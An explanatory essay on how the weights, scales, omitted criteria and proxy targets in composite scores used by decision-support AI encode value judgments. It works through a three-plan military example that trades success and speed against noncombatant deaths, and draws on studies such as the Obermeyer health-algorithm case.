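# Value Judgments in the Weighted Composite Scores of Decision-Support AI

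## What a weighted composite score is and how decision-support AI uses one

A composite score combines several measures of an option, a system or a situation into one number. For example, the United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In a weighted composite score, each measure has a weight that someone has to set. *State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development* (Saisana and Tarantola, 2002) includes the difficulty of doing so in its definition, which says that the measures have no common unit and that there is "no obvious way of weighting" them. The weights determine how much of one good may be given up for more of another. Even if a weight appears as a decimal in a settings menu, setting it is a moral judgment when the goods are hours and human lives.

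Decision-support AI is software that predicts, ranks or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Armed forces have adopted it quickly. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military's Maven Smart System had 20,000 active users by 2025 and that every combatant command held licenses by early 2026. A composite score would belong to "generate", one of six functions the paper describes for such systems, in which the software might give an artillery officer a prioritized list of threats and suggest the units best able to engage them. Any such ranking needs a rule for combining different kinds of factors, though the rule need not be a weighted sum.

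The formal study of these rules is multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several goals at once. *Fifty years of multiple criteria decision analysis* (Greco, Słowiński and Wallenius, 2025) places it within operational research, the mathematical study of how to run organizations and operations. *Short MCDM History* (Steuer and Zionts) starts with Benjamin Franklin, who supposedly listed the arguments for and against a decision on opposite sides of a sheet, then struck out arguments of equal importance until only one side had any left. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker considered mathematical problems with several objectives in 1951. In the mid-1960s, Bernard Roy and colleagues developed ELECTRE, which builds a network of preferences between options instead of calculating a total score for each. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book established the theory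 behind most weighted scoring.

### The parts of a score

Suppose a commander is choosing among three plans, which the military calls courses of action, for the same operation. The criteria, or goals used to compare the plans, are success, speed and avoiding harm to noncombatants. Each criterion needs a measure, a quantity that stands for it in the data.

| | Chance of success | Hours to completion | Expected noncombatant deaths |
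|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.90 | 6 | 8 |
| Plan B | 0.85 | 18 | 2 |
| Plan C | 0.70 | 30 | 0 |

Plan A is best on success and speed, Plan C is best on harm, and Plan B is in between on everything. An analyst could drop a plan without using weights if it were worse than another on every measure, but none of these plans is, so the table alone does not rank them.

Probabilities, hours and deaths cannot go straight into one sum. Scaling converts them to a common range, here from 0 for the worst of the three plans to 1 for the best:

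x = (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

For Plan B this gives (0.85 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.75 on success. On speed and harm the largest value is the worst, so the calculations are (18 − 30) / (6 − 30) = 0.50 for speed and (2 − 8) / (0 − 8) = 0.75 for harm. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls this a local scale, because the options set its ends. On a global scale the analyst sets the ends independently of the options. A zero on a local scale means only that an option is the worst of those compared, so Plan C gets 0 for success even though it has a 70 percent chance of succeeding.

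The weights and the aggregation rule come next. The commonest rule is the weighted sum,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a scaled criterion, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Let the weights be 0.4 for success, 0.4 for speed and 0.2 for avoiding harm.

| | Success (0.4) | Speed (0.4) | Avoiding harm (0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
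| Plan B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Plan C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Plan B's score, for instance, is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15. Sorting the scores ranks the plans A, B, C. Plan A comes first despite having the most expected deaths because a weighted sum lets its lead on success and speed compensate for the worst possible result on harm.

Only the gaps between these scores are meaningful, because the zero point is arbitrary. The gap between B and C is three times the gap between A and B, but Plan A is not four times as good as Plan C. Adding the weighted criteria together is also valid only if the trade a person would make between two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. A commander who would wait twelve hours to spare six lives when the plan is nearly sure to work, but not when it is a gamble, breaks that condition. The Government Analysis Function's practical test is to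 listen for the words "it depends" when people state their preferences.

### Facts and values in the same number

How many noncombatants Plan A would kill is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer, but how much a death should count against an hour of delay is a question of value that intelligence reporting cannot settle. Multi-criteria decision analysis assigns the two questions to people in different roles. In the Government Analysis Function's scheme, subject matter experts advise on how each option performs without bringing in their own preferences, and "decision stakeholders" supply the preferences from which the weights are derived. One person may hold both roles, but the two questions remain separate.

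The factual inputs vary in reliability. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns commanders that predictions based on physical laws differ from predictions about human interaction, which lack accurate models and direct observations. Travel time in the three plans depends mostly on physics, while the chance of success depends on what the enemy does. After scaling, both are decimals between 0 and 1, so they look equally reliable.

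When a composite score changes, the score alone doesn't show whether the facts or the values behind it changed. Suppose Plan B's score drops overnight from 0.65 to 0.60. The intelligence staff may have raised the expected deaths from 2 to 4, which lowers the plan's scaled value on harm from 0.75 to 0.50. Or somebody may have changed the weights to 0.3 for success, 0.6 for speed and 0.1 for avoiding harm. Either change alone gives exactly 0.60, but a commander would respond very differently to the news that more people will probably die than to the news that the staff now care less about avoiding deaths.

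*Tools for Composite Indicators Building* (Nardo, Saisana and colleagues, 2005) lists the selection of measures, the treatment of missing values and the choice of aggregation rule, along with the weights, as places where judgment enters a composite score. It warns that people can use such choices to manipulate the results. In the three-plan example, somebody decided to leave damage to homes and risk to the commander's own troops out of the criteria, and adjusting the three weights cannot make the score account for them.

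### Three uses in AI systems

A composite score can rank options for a person, serve as the goal that a program optimizes, or grade the AI system itself. These uses involve much the same arithmetic but differ in who sees the result and what they can do about it.

Ranking options for a person is the use closest to the three-plan example, and it raises the hardest questions in targeting and planning software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that systems which present commanders with ranked courses of action are now operational, and that Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on lethal autonomy, does not cover them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes one way the ranking might work. An AI wargame simulates each friendly plan, compares the plans on probability of success, estimated damage and reliability,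 and recommends the optimal one. The interface would justify each predicted outcome and show the phases in which a plan gains or loses its advantage. These features explain the predictions, but choosing one "optimal" plan on three criteria also requires a judgment about how much damage a better chance of success is worth, and a commander would need that explained too.

In the second use, nobody looks at the individual choices. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, a study partly funded by the US Department of Defense, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) note that a computer can simulate far more situations than a staff could judge one by one. They propose that people design the ethical measures beforehand, the program compare options by a weighted sum, and a commander then choose among a few options. Their synthetic test compares two scenarios to find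 which is more favorable for using an autonomous weapon, scoring each on "force protection" and "proportionality". The second measure is named after the rule of war that expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The first scenario averages 15 on force protection and 4 on proportionality, and the second averages 8 and 10.

Akay and colleagues then calculate the weights with three formulas. Two of them give force protection a weight of 0.54 or 0.50, and the first scenario scores slightly higher. The third, which also uses an expert's prior estimates, gives force protection a weight of only 0.07, and the second scenario scores higher, 9.86 to 4.77. The averages are the same in every case, so the ranking depends on the choice of formula. They add that an autonomous system could use the same approach to derive its own weights and then decide whether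 to fire.

The use of composite scores that most AI developers would recognize is grading, because leaderboards with an overall score for safety or ability depend on it. In a military example, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gives language models the documents for ten invented crises and asks for a mission analysis, the brief in which a planning staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. An AI judge checks each brief against expert-written requirements, 1,257 in all. A brief gains 9 points for including something critically important, 5 for something important and 2 for a useful nuance, and it loses 5 for a recoverable wrong move and 9 for a critical one. Dividing the total by the sum of the positive weights gives a perfect brief a score of 1. The best of twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.574.

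The value judgments are easy to find here. The experts define a critical wrong move as one that "partial credit must not offset", but in a weighted sum, partial credit does offset it. In the paper's worked example, a brief that meets three requirements worth 16 points and makes a critical wrong move still scores 0.44. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore report the number of critical wrong moves separately. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves but came fifth by score, which might matter to a staff that fears a confident mistake more than an omission.

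Still, the weights hardly affect the order of the models. Counting every item equally gives a ranking that has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the weighted one, where 1 would be an identical order. This is probably because models that catch more of the critical points also catch more of the minor ones. With the three plans, however, the criteria conflict, because the fast plan is also the deadly one. Weights matter most when criteria conflict, as they often do in military planning.

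Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that developers now use checklists of this type as reward signals in training, as well as for grading. A weight that began as an examiner's opinion of what matters then helps determine what a model learns to do.

### The case for a single number

There are good reasons composite scores have survived decades of criticism. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) notes that they summarize complicated realities for decision-makers, are easier to interpret than many separate indicators, make it possible to track progress over time, and can promote accountability. A commander can compare three plans on three measures without a summary, but with forty plans and a dozen measures, most people will attend only to the few columns they happen to notice.

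The Handbook quotes the economist Andrew Sharpe on a long-standing dispute. "Aggregators" believe that a summary figure can capture something real and will attract policymakers' attention. "Non-aggregators" would publish only the separate indicators, because they consider the weighting arbitrary. According to Nardo and colleagues, the economist Amartya Sen first opposed composites but changed his mind when the Human Development Index put his own idea of human capabilities into practice.

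The non-aggregators are right that no calculation yields the correct weights. But a commander who reads the three columns and picks Plan A has also traded eight expected deaths for speed and a better chance of success, without stating the trade. Leaving out the formula does preserve the freedom to respond to something that no criterion covers, which matters a good deal in war. The Government Analysis Function concedes that its methods rarely capture every nuance of a decision and treats them as an aid to the decision-maker.

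Another advantage is consistency. A multi-criteria analysis indicates what people should choose if they stick to the preferences they have already stated. A staff that applies one set of weights all week cannot treat a noncombatant death as less serious on Thursday than on Monday just because a different officer gave the briefing. However, the analysis is consistent only with the stated weights, so any error in them will affect every decision that week.

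Recording the scores and weights behind a composite score also lets readers check it. The British guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) values the method for its transparent record of evidence and assumptions, but allows it only for narrowing a long list of options and requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis after that. In the guide's example, four hypothetical options are scored on four criteria, and Option A leads Option C by 85 to 78.5. When the weight on the second criterion rises from 50 to 60 percent, with smaller cuts elsewhere, C overtakes A by 83 to 82.5. But an earlier table gives Option C only 40 points on the first criterion, while the later tables give it 80. With 40, C would score 75 under the new weights and A would stay ahead. Readers could not catch this discrepancy if the guide gave only the ranking.

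## How weights and scales set the rate at which goals are traded

A weighted sum puts a price on each measure in terms of every other, and anyone who knows the weights and the scales can work it out. When a measure improves by one unit, its scaled value rises by 1/R, where R is the scale range, the distance between the values that score 0 and 1. The total score then rises by w/R. For two measures i and j, one unit of i is therefore worth

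(wᵢ / Rᵢ) / (wⱼ / Rⱼ)

units of j. This is the exchange rate. Decision analysts usually call it a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a lesser achievement on another.

For the three plans with their original weights, the prices are as follows.

| | Weight | Scale range | Change in score per unit |
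|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.4 | 20 percentage points | 0.0200 per point |
| Speed | 0.4 | 24 hours | 0.0167 per hour |
| Avoiding harm | 0.2 | 8 deaths | 0.0250 per death |

One expected noncombatant death counts as much in the score as (0.2/8) / (0.4/24) = 1.5 hours of delay, or as 1.25 percentage points in the probability of success. A commander who approves these weights in effect agrees to accept one more such death whenever doing so would finish the operation more than 1.5 hours sooner or make success more than 1.25 percentage points more likely.

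The sentence is much easier to disagree with than the numbers 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. At 1.5 hours per death, sparing six lives justifies a wait of only nine hours. A commander who would wait twelve hours to spare six lives values each life at two hours or more, and should refuse to sign.

The exchange rate also explains why Plan A beat Plan B. Plan A finishes 12 hours sooner, and its 5-point higher chance of success is worth another 6 hours. Its six extra deaths offset 9 of those 18 hours, so it wins by the equivalent of 9 hours.

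### Why a weight does not measure importance

A weight alone does not show how much of one goal a system will give up for another, because that also depends on the scale used to measure each goal. Yet most people who see a weight of 0.4 on speed and 0.2 on avoiding harm will conclude that speed is twice as important, and designers often read their own weights this way. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2019) describes a program that learns to drive by minimizing a weighted sum of penalties, for example for collisions and for straying from the desired speed. It explains the weights as the "importance" of each penalty and gives five of them, from 0.01 to 20, which the designers found by trial and error. A passenger could not work out from any one of these weights how much risk of a collision the car will accept to keep up its speed.

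Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a way to test the rate at which a scoring formula trades progress against collisions. They find the number of kilometres per collision at which driving scores the same as staying put, and compare it with a level of risk that people accept. They reviewed 19 publications on self-driving software, and most of the scoring formulas they tested failed. The designers had chosen weights without working out the rate those weights implied, and presumably had not meant to build reckless cars.

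Munda and Nardo (2005) argue in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* that setting weights by importance is an error of principle. They start from the OECD's 2003 advice to put greater weight on components that people consider more significant. They then lower one of an option's scaled variables by one unit and ask how far a second variable must rise to restore the total. In a weighted sum, the answer is always the first variable's weight divided by the second's, whatever the levels of the variables. The weights therefore fix the rates of substitution and cannot also express anything else, such as importance.

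Someone who thinks that protecting species matters more than economic output will think so whatever scale a statistician uses to record output. The rate of substitution between the two goals changes with that scale, so Munda and Nardo conclude that it cannot represent importance in the ordinary sense.

Their illustration is slightly unfair, because switching from a country's total output to its output per head changes the measure, not just the unit. Converting hours to minutes would not change the three plans' scores, since the values and the range would both be multiplied by 60. Their argument still holds, though, because it depends only on the fact that the range matters.

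"Importance" can still have a meaning that fits a weighted sum. According to the British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis*, a weight reflects both how far the options differ on a criterion and how much that difference matters. In its example, a family is choosing a toaster. The father cares most about even toasting, but every model on the shortlist toasts well, so the family gives evenness only 15 points out of 100. The £12 gap between the cheapest and most expensive toasters gets 30. These weights imply that the family would pay £6 more for the better of the two evenness ratings, which they can check against their own feelings.

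Applied to the plans, weights of 0.4 for delay and 0.2 for deaths mean that 24 hours of delay matter twice as much as eight deaths. The statement "speed is twice as important as avoiding harm" is not enough to set the weights, because it leaves out the ranges of delay and deaths being compared.

Some other aggregation rules allow weights to mean importance. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, describe one that goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. It compares options in pairs and gives the whole weight of each criterion to whichever option does better on it, however small the margin, so a weight works like a number of votes. With the original weights, Plan A would beat Plan B by 0.8 to 0.2, and would still do so if it killed eight thousand people instead of eight. Weights can express pure importance only if the size of a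 difference no longer counts.

Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, give a more general formula, which covers weighted sums, weighted products and the rules in between. In it the exchange rate has three factors:

(wᵢ / wⱼ) × (slope of i's scaling / slope of j's scaling) × (xⱼ / xᵢ)^(1 − β)

The slope is the change in the scaled value per unit of the measure, and β sets how easily one criterion can substitute for another. In a weighted sum, β is 1, so the last factor equals 1. If the scaling is also linear from 0 to 1, each slope is 1/R, and the formula reduces to the exchange rate above. With a smaller β, a gain on a criterion is worth more to an option that does badly on it, as in a weighted product, where β is 0.

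The ratio of the weights equals the exchange rate only if β is 1 and the slopes are the same. Different people may well have chosen a program's weights, scaling and aggregation rule, so a review of the weights alone would cover only one of the three factors.

### How the scale range changes the rate

Suppose the commander decides that the original weights undervalue lives and changes them to 0.4 for success, 0.2 for speed and 0.4 for avoiding harm. A death now counts as much as 6 hours of delay, and Plan B beats Plan A by 0.70 to 0.60. Then somebody adds Plan D, which has an 80 percent chance of success, takes 10 hours and has 40 expected deaths. Nobody would choose Plan D, because Plan A is better on all three measures. But adding it changes every plan's score, because the worst value for harm is now 40 deaths instead of 8.

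| | Score before Plan D | Score after Plan D |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Plan B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Plan C | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Plan D | | 0.37 |

Plan A now wins by a wide margin, although the weights and forecasts haven't changed. Its eight deaths scored 0 on harm when they were the worst result on the list, but they score 0.80 now that the worst result is forty deaths. The same weight of 0.4 is spread over a range five times as long, so one death now counts as much as 1.2 hours instead of 6.

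An analyst could prevent this by dropping Plan D before scaling the rest, but that would not work for similar plans. If Plan D took five hours instead of ten, it would be the fastest plan on the list and the analyst would have to keep it. Plan A would still lead, by 0.91 to 0.78.

The other remedy is to change the weights along with the range. To keep a death equivalent to 6 hours on the longer scale, and leave the rate between success and speed unchanged, the weight on harm would have to rise from 0.40 to 0.77. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* therefore forbids analysts to derive weights from importance alone. But people tend not to adjust weights this way unprompted. In the experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, weights from direct ratings of importance did not change with the range.

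The problem is worse when software generates the plans as well as scoring them. If it scales each batch by the best and worst plans in that batch, one reckless plan makes each death count for less in every plan's score. The commander's weights would then set a different trade-off between deaths and other goals from one batch to the next. A planner who preferred Plan A could also move it to the top of the ranking by submitting Plan D.

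The same reversal can happen in measuring well-being. Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting weights in multidimensional indices of well-being and deprivation*, compare two imaginary people, Ann, who has an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 90 years, and Bob, who has $2,000 and 50 years. They divide each figure by the society's median and weight the two results equally. With medians of $2,500 and 80 years, Ann scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.71. If the rest of society declines and the medians fall to $1,000 and 60 years, Bob scores higher, by 1.42 to 1.25. Their own incomes and life expectancies haven't changed, but the index now treats a year of life as worth about $17 of income instead of about $31.

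A fixed, or global, scale avoids this problem. For options that arrive one at a time, *Multi-criteria analysis* suggests scoring the lowest acceptable value as 0 and the best feasible value as 100. Plan D then could not change the rate used to compare Plans A and B. But someone still has to decide the largest number of noncombatant deaths that anyone could accept.

Choosing the endpoints of a scale is as consequential as choosing a weight. With the weights at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and the other two ranges as before, Plan B beats Plan A only if the harm scale is shorter than 12 deaths. At exactly 12, a death counts for 4 hours and the plans tie. An engineer might set the scale at 100 deaths so that no plan exceeds it. This would look like a sensible technical precaution, but it would make a death count for 29 minutes. Fixed scales are still the better choice, because people can set the endpoints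 once, in public, before anyone knows which plan they will favor.

### Stated weights and actual influence

An exchange rate describes the trade between two options. It does not reveal which criterion does most to separate the high scores from the low ones across a whole list, and that is often what people have in mind when they ask what a score is "really" based on. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure this with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. It is the fraction by which the variance of the composite score would fall, on average, if one could hold a single variable fixed:

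Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Here y is the composite score and E[y | xᵢ] is its average among options with the same value of xᵢ. If the relation between xᵢ and y is a straight line, Sᵢ is the squared correlation between them.

They illustrate it with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration when judging staff. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1 each, publications have a correlation ratio of 0.78, and teaching and administration have 0.02 each. The dean can correct for this by rescaling all three to the same variance. But if good teachers also tend to be good administrators, with a correlation of 0.7, then even after rescaling, teaching and administration have a ratio of 0.66 each and publications only 0.23.

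Paruolo and colleagues then tested six published indices: the 2009 and 2010 versions of the Human Development Index, the university rankings from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Times Higher Education Supplement, the Index of African Governance, and the Sustainable Society Index. Some of the mismatches they found were large.

| Index | Variable | Stated weight | Correlation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
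| Human Development Index 2009 | Enrollment in education | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| | Income per head | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Times Higher Education 2008 | Employers' opinion | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| | Staff per student | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| | Sustainable world | 0.29 | 0.06 |

In the 2009 Human Development Index, one variable has three times the weight of another but nearly the same influence, because countries that do well on one variable tend to do well on all of them. The paper calls these weights "little more than cosmetic". For the Times ranking, Saltelli and colleagues rescale the ratios to add up to 100 percent. They find that employers' opinion has a weight of 10 but 24 percent of the influence, while staff per student, the main indicator of teaching, has a weight of 20 but only 9 percent of the influence. The 2010 Human Development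 Index did best, with three equally weighted components whose ratios are between 0.84 and 0.90.

Changing the weights often would not have given each component its stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would do so in five of the indices. In four of them, the only solution included negative weights, so a country or university would have lost points for doing well on some component. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a usable solution, which raised the weight of "sustainable world" to 0.41 and cut that of "sustainable use of resources" to 0.16.

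Some of the gap comes from the method of comparison. The developers had mostly not stated how much influence each variable should have, so Paruolo and colleagues inferred the target from the weights. The correlation ratio also depends on the square of a weight. If two uncorrelated criteria had equal variance and weights of 0.4 and 0.2, the first would have four times the influence of the second, and the comparison would count this as a discrepancy even though nothing is wrong. But squaring cannot explain why one of two equally weighted components in the Sustainable Society Index had ten times the influence of the other. The index's components are negatively correlated, so they partly cancel out in the sum.

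Military plans are likely to have this problem, since faster plans are often deadlier. Suppose the criteria are speed, avoiding harm and chance of success, and the dean's second case changes only in that the correlated pair, here speed and avoiding harm, has a correlation of −0.7 instead of 0.7. Although all three criteria have equal weights, success has a correlation ratio of 0.63 and the other two have 0.06 each, so the ranking would depend mostly on chance of success.

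Low influence is sometimes appropriate. If every plan would kill the same number of people, harm should not affect the ranking. But a commander who puts a high weight on harm probably expects it to affect the ranking, and would want to know if it hardly does.

### What a constant rate assumes

With straight-line scaling, the exchange rate is the same everywhere on the scale. At 6 hours per death, the eighth death counts for 6 hours, just as the first does. A serious moral argument for this is that a victim's life is worth no less because other people died in the same attack. But analysts often assume a straight line only because it is simple. The British guide to options appraisal does so in its "light touch" method and leaves anything more elaborate to a full analysis.

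The alternative is a value function, a curve that converts a measure into its scaled value, so that equal steps in the measure can change the value by different amounts. The table compares three value functions for harm, using the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and the original scale of 0 to 8 deaths. The first is the straight line. In the second, the loss of value grows with the square of the number of deaths, and in the third, with the square root.

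| Loss of value grows with | Price of the first death | Price of the eighth death | Score of Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the number of deaths | 6 hours | 6 hours | 0.70 |
| its square | 45 minutes | 11 hours 15 minutes | 0.78 |
| its square root | 17 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes | 0.60 |

All three scales treat eight deaths as equivalent to 48 hours, and Plan A scores 0.60 under each. Plan B leads clearly under the first two and only ties under the third. The square might suit someone who believes that a massacre does damage beyond the individual deaths, for instance by ending a ceasefire, but it counts the first death for very little. The square root suits someone who thinks the biggest moral difference is between killing nobody and killing somebody. It also implies that once seven people are going to die, an eighth death matters much less, which few commanders would want to defend in public.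 The weights are identical in all three rows, so a commander who saw only the weights could not tell which of these views the software applied.

Putting one measure on a nonlinear scale also changes how much of it is needed to offset a loss in another. Until 2010 the Human Development Index added up its components but took the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar counted for less in a rich country than in a poor one. This is reasonable in itself, but it also means that making up for a lost year of life takes more dollars in a rich country. Decancq and Lugo calculate that the index's implied value for an extra year of life expectancy was nearly $7,000 in Belgium and about $300 in Côte d'Ivoire. They cite the economist Martin Ravallion, who objected that the index treated life as far less valuable in poor countries and that its creators had never made this judgment explicit.

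Measuring harm in the three plans by expected deaths involves another assumption. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of killing 100 people counts as one death, the same as killing one person for certain. Some commanders would accept that, since over many operations the totals should be about equal. Others would give up a good deal to avoid any risk of killing a hundred people at once.

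Decision theory represents attitudes to risk with utility, which *Multi-criteria analysis* distinguishes from value. Utility covers both how good an outcome is and how the person feels about risk, and analysts measure it by asking people to choose between hypothetical wagers. Ordinary scoring involves no wagers, so it captures only value. Munda and Nardo go further, holding that nobody can derive weights from trade-offs if the scores are uncertain. Every forecast of deaths in war is uncertain, so on their view the three-plan table could not support a weighted sum.

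A curved harm scale can distinguish a certain death from a 1 percent chance of a hundred deaths only if the curve is applied to each possible outcome before averaging. After averaging, both are recorded as 1, and any curve will treat them alike. If the loss grows with the square of the deaths, the certain death has a loss of 1 and the gamble has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100² = 100. If it grows with the square root, the certain death still has a loss of 1, but the gamble's expected loss is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which makes the gamble the better choice. A program that stores only the expected deaths for each plan will give both the same harm score, whatever weights or curves the commander chooses later.

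## Value judgments in choosing and measuring what counts

A commander who sets weights on success, speed and avoiding harm can trade only those three goals against each other. Suppose Plan B would wreck the plant that supplies 50,000 people with water, while Plans A and C would leave it running. With the revised weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, Plan B still scores 0.70 and beats Plan A, because water supply is not a criterion. Leaving a criterion out gives it a weight of zero, so the slightest gain on another criterion can outweigh any loss on it. If the staff added water supply as a fourth criterion and shrank the other weights in proportion, giving water supply any weight above 0.09 would put Plan A ahead.

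Leaving a factor out of a composite score gives it a weight of zero. Few commanders would sign a statement that water for 50,000 people counts for nothing, but they are never asked to because the zero doesn't appear in any table. Factors are often omitted just because nobody has the data. Nardo and colleagues warn that composite scores can lead to wrong policies if their developers ignore whatever is difficult to measure.

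An omitted criterion can still have some influence on the score if an included measure is correlated with it. Plans that kill fewer people usually injure fewer as well, so putting weight on deaths helps limit injuries too. No measure in the three-plan table protects the water plant in this way.

### Counting the same thing twice

A staff can also give a goal extra weight by measuring it more than once. If success, speed and avoiding harm each have a weight of one third, plans A and B tie at 0.67. Suppose the staff then splits speed into time to start and time to finish, both counted from the commander's order, and weights all four measures equally. The plans start after 1, 9 and 17 hours and finish, as before, after 6, 18 and 30.

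| | Success | Time to start | Time to finish | Avoiding harm | Score with finish time only | Score with both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Plan B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Plan C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Plan A now wins clearly, though the plans haven't changed and the weights are still equal. Speed now has half of the total weight instead of a third. An hour's delay at the start usually delays the finish by an hour too, so the plan loses points twice, and one death now counts as much as 1.2 hours of delay instead of 3. A planner who preferred Plan B could instead split harm into deaths and injuries. If injuries rise in proportion to deaths, Plan B then wins by 0.69 to 0.50.

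Maggino (2009), in *How to define weighting systems for composite indicators*, identifies both sources of this problem. Equal weighting gives more weight to components with more indicators and to indicators that correlate because they measure the same thing. Maggino also reports the main argument for equal weights, that they confine subjective judgment to the choice of indicators, which people can debate more easily than numerical weights. This is an advantage, but the table shows how much the choice of indicators can affect the result.

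The simplest repair is to divide speed's original third between the two times, which restores the tie. But the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the staff should do this. Deaths and displacement may rise together from plan to plan, yet a count of deaths omits the harm to a family driven from its home. A better test is whether the commander would still care about one measure if the other were the same for every plan. If all three plans finished at the same hour, an early start might still matter because the enemy was about to move, and it would then deserve its own weight. Only someone who knows the operation's purpose can apply this test.

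### Measuring cost in place of need

Many goals are hard to observe, so designers use a proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal. The best-known case of a proxy going wrong in decision-support software is from 2019. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In the health system studied, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrollment, and doctors were asked to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

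The program was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, using insurance claims and excluding race. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 with their later costs and health. The score was a fair forecast of cost, since Black and White patients with the same score had about the same later costs. But it was not a fair guide to need, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

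The two findings are compatible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. To estimate the effect on enrollment, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

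They then trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what the models predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
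| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

No row is simply correct. The care program existed partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable. A hospital that mainly wants to cut spending might choose the first row, and one that wants to reach the sickest patients would choose the last. Choosing the target therefore means choosing what the program is for, although in this case it looked like a technical question about data.

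Leaving the final decision to doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Within the same score bands, random enrollment would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. The new target was a composite score, so somebody had to decide how much weight to give cost relative to health.

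The case led to scrutiny and further research. According to press reports in the AI Incident Database, New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the algorithm in 2019. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that giving a model more data can worsen the errors caused by a bad proxy. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives where police make more arrests for the same behavior. The person in the more heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer offenses. Adding the neighborhood to the model improves its forecasts of arrest but can worsen its forecasts of crime by raising the risk score of the person who offends less.

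Researchers have also proposed ways to catch bad proxies before deployment. *RISED* (2026), a framework for auditing medical software, requires that any measure of need used in its fairness check be independent of the outcome the model was trained on, and that a clinician be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use of services. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts acceptable outcomes better than an unacceptable one, such as race, though someone must still decide which outcomes are unacceptable.

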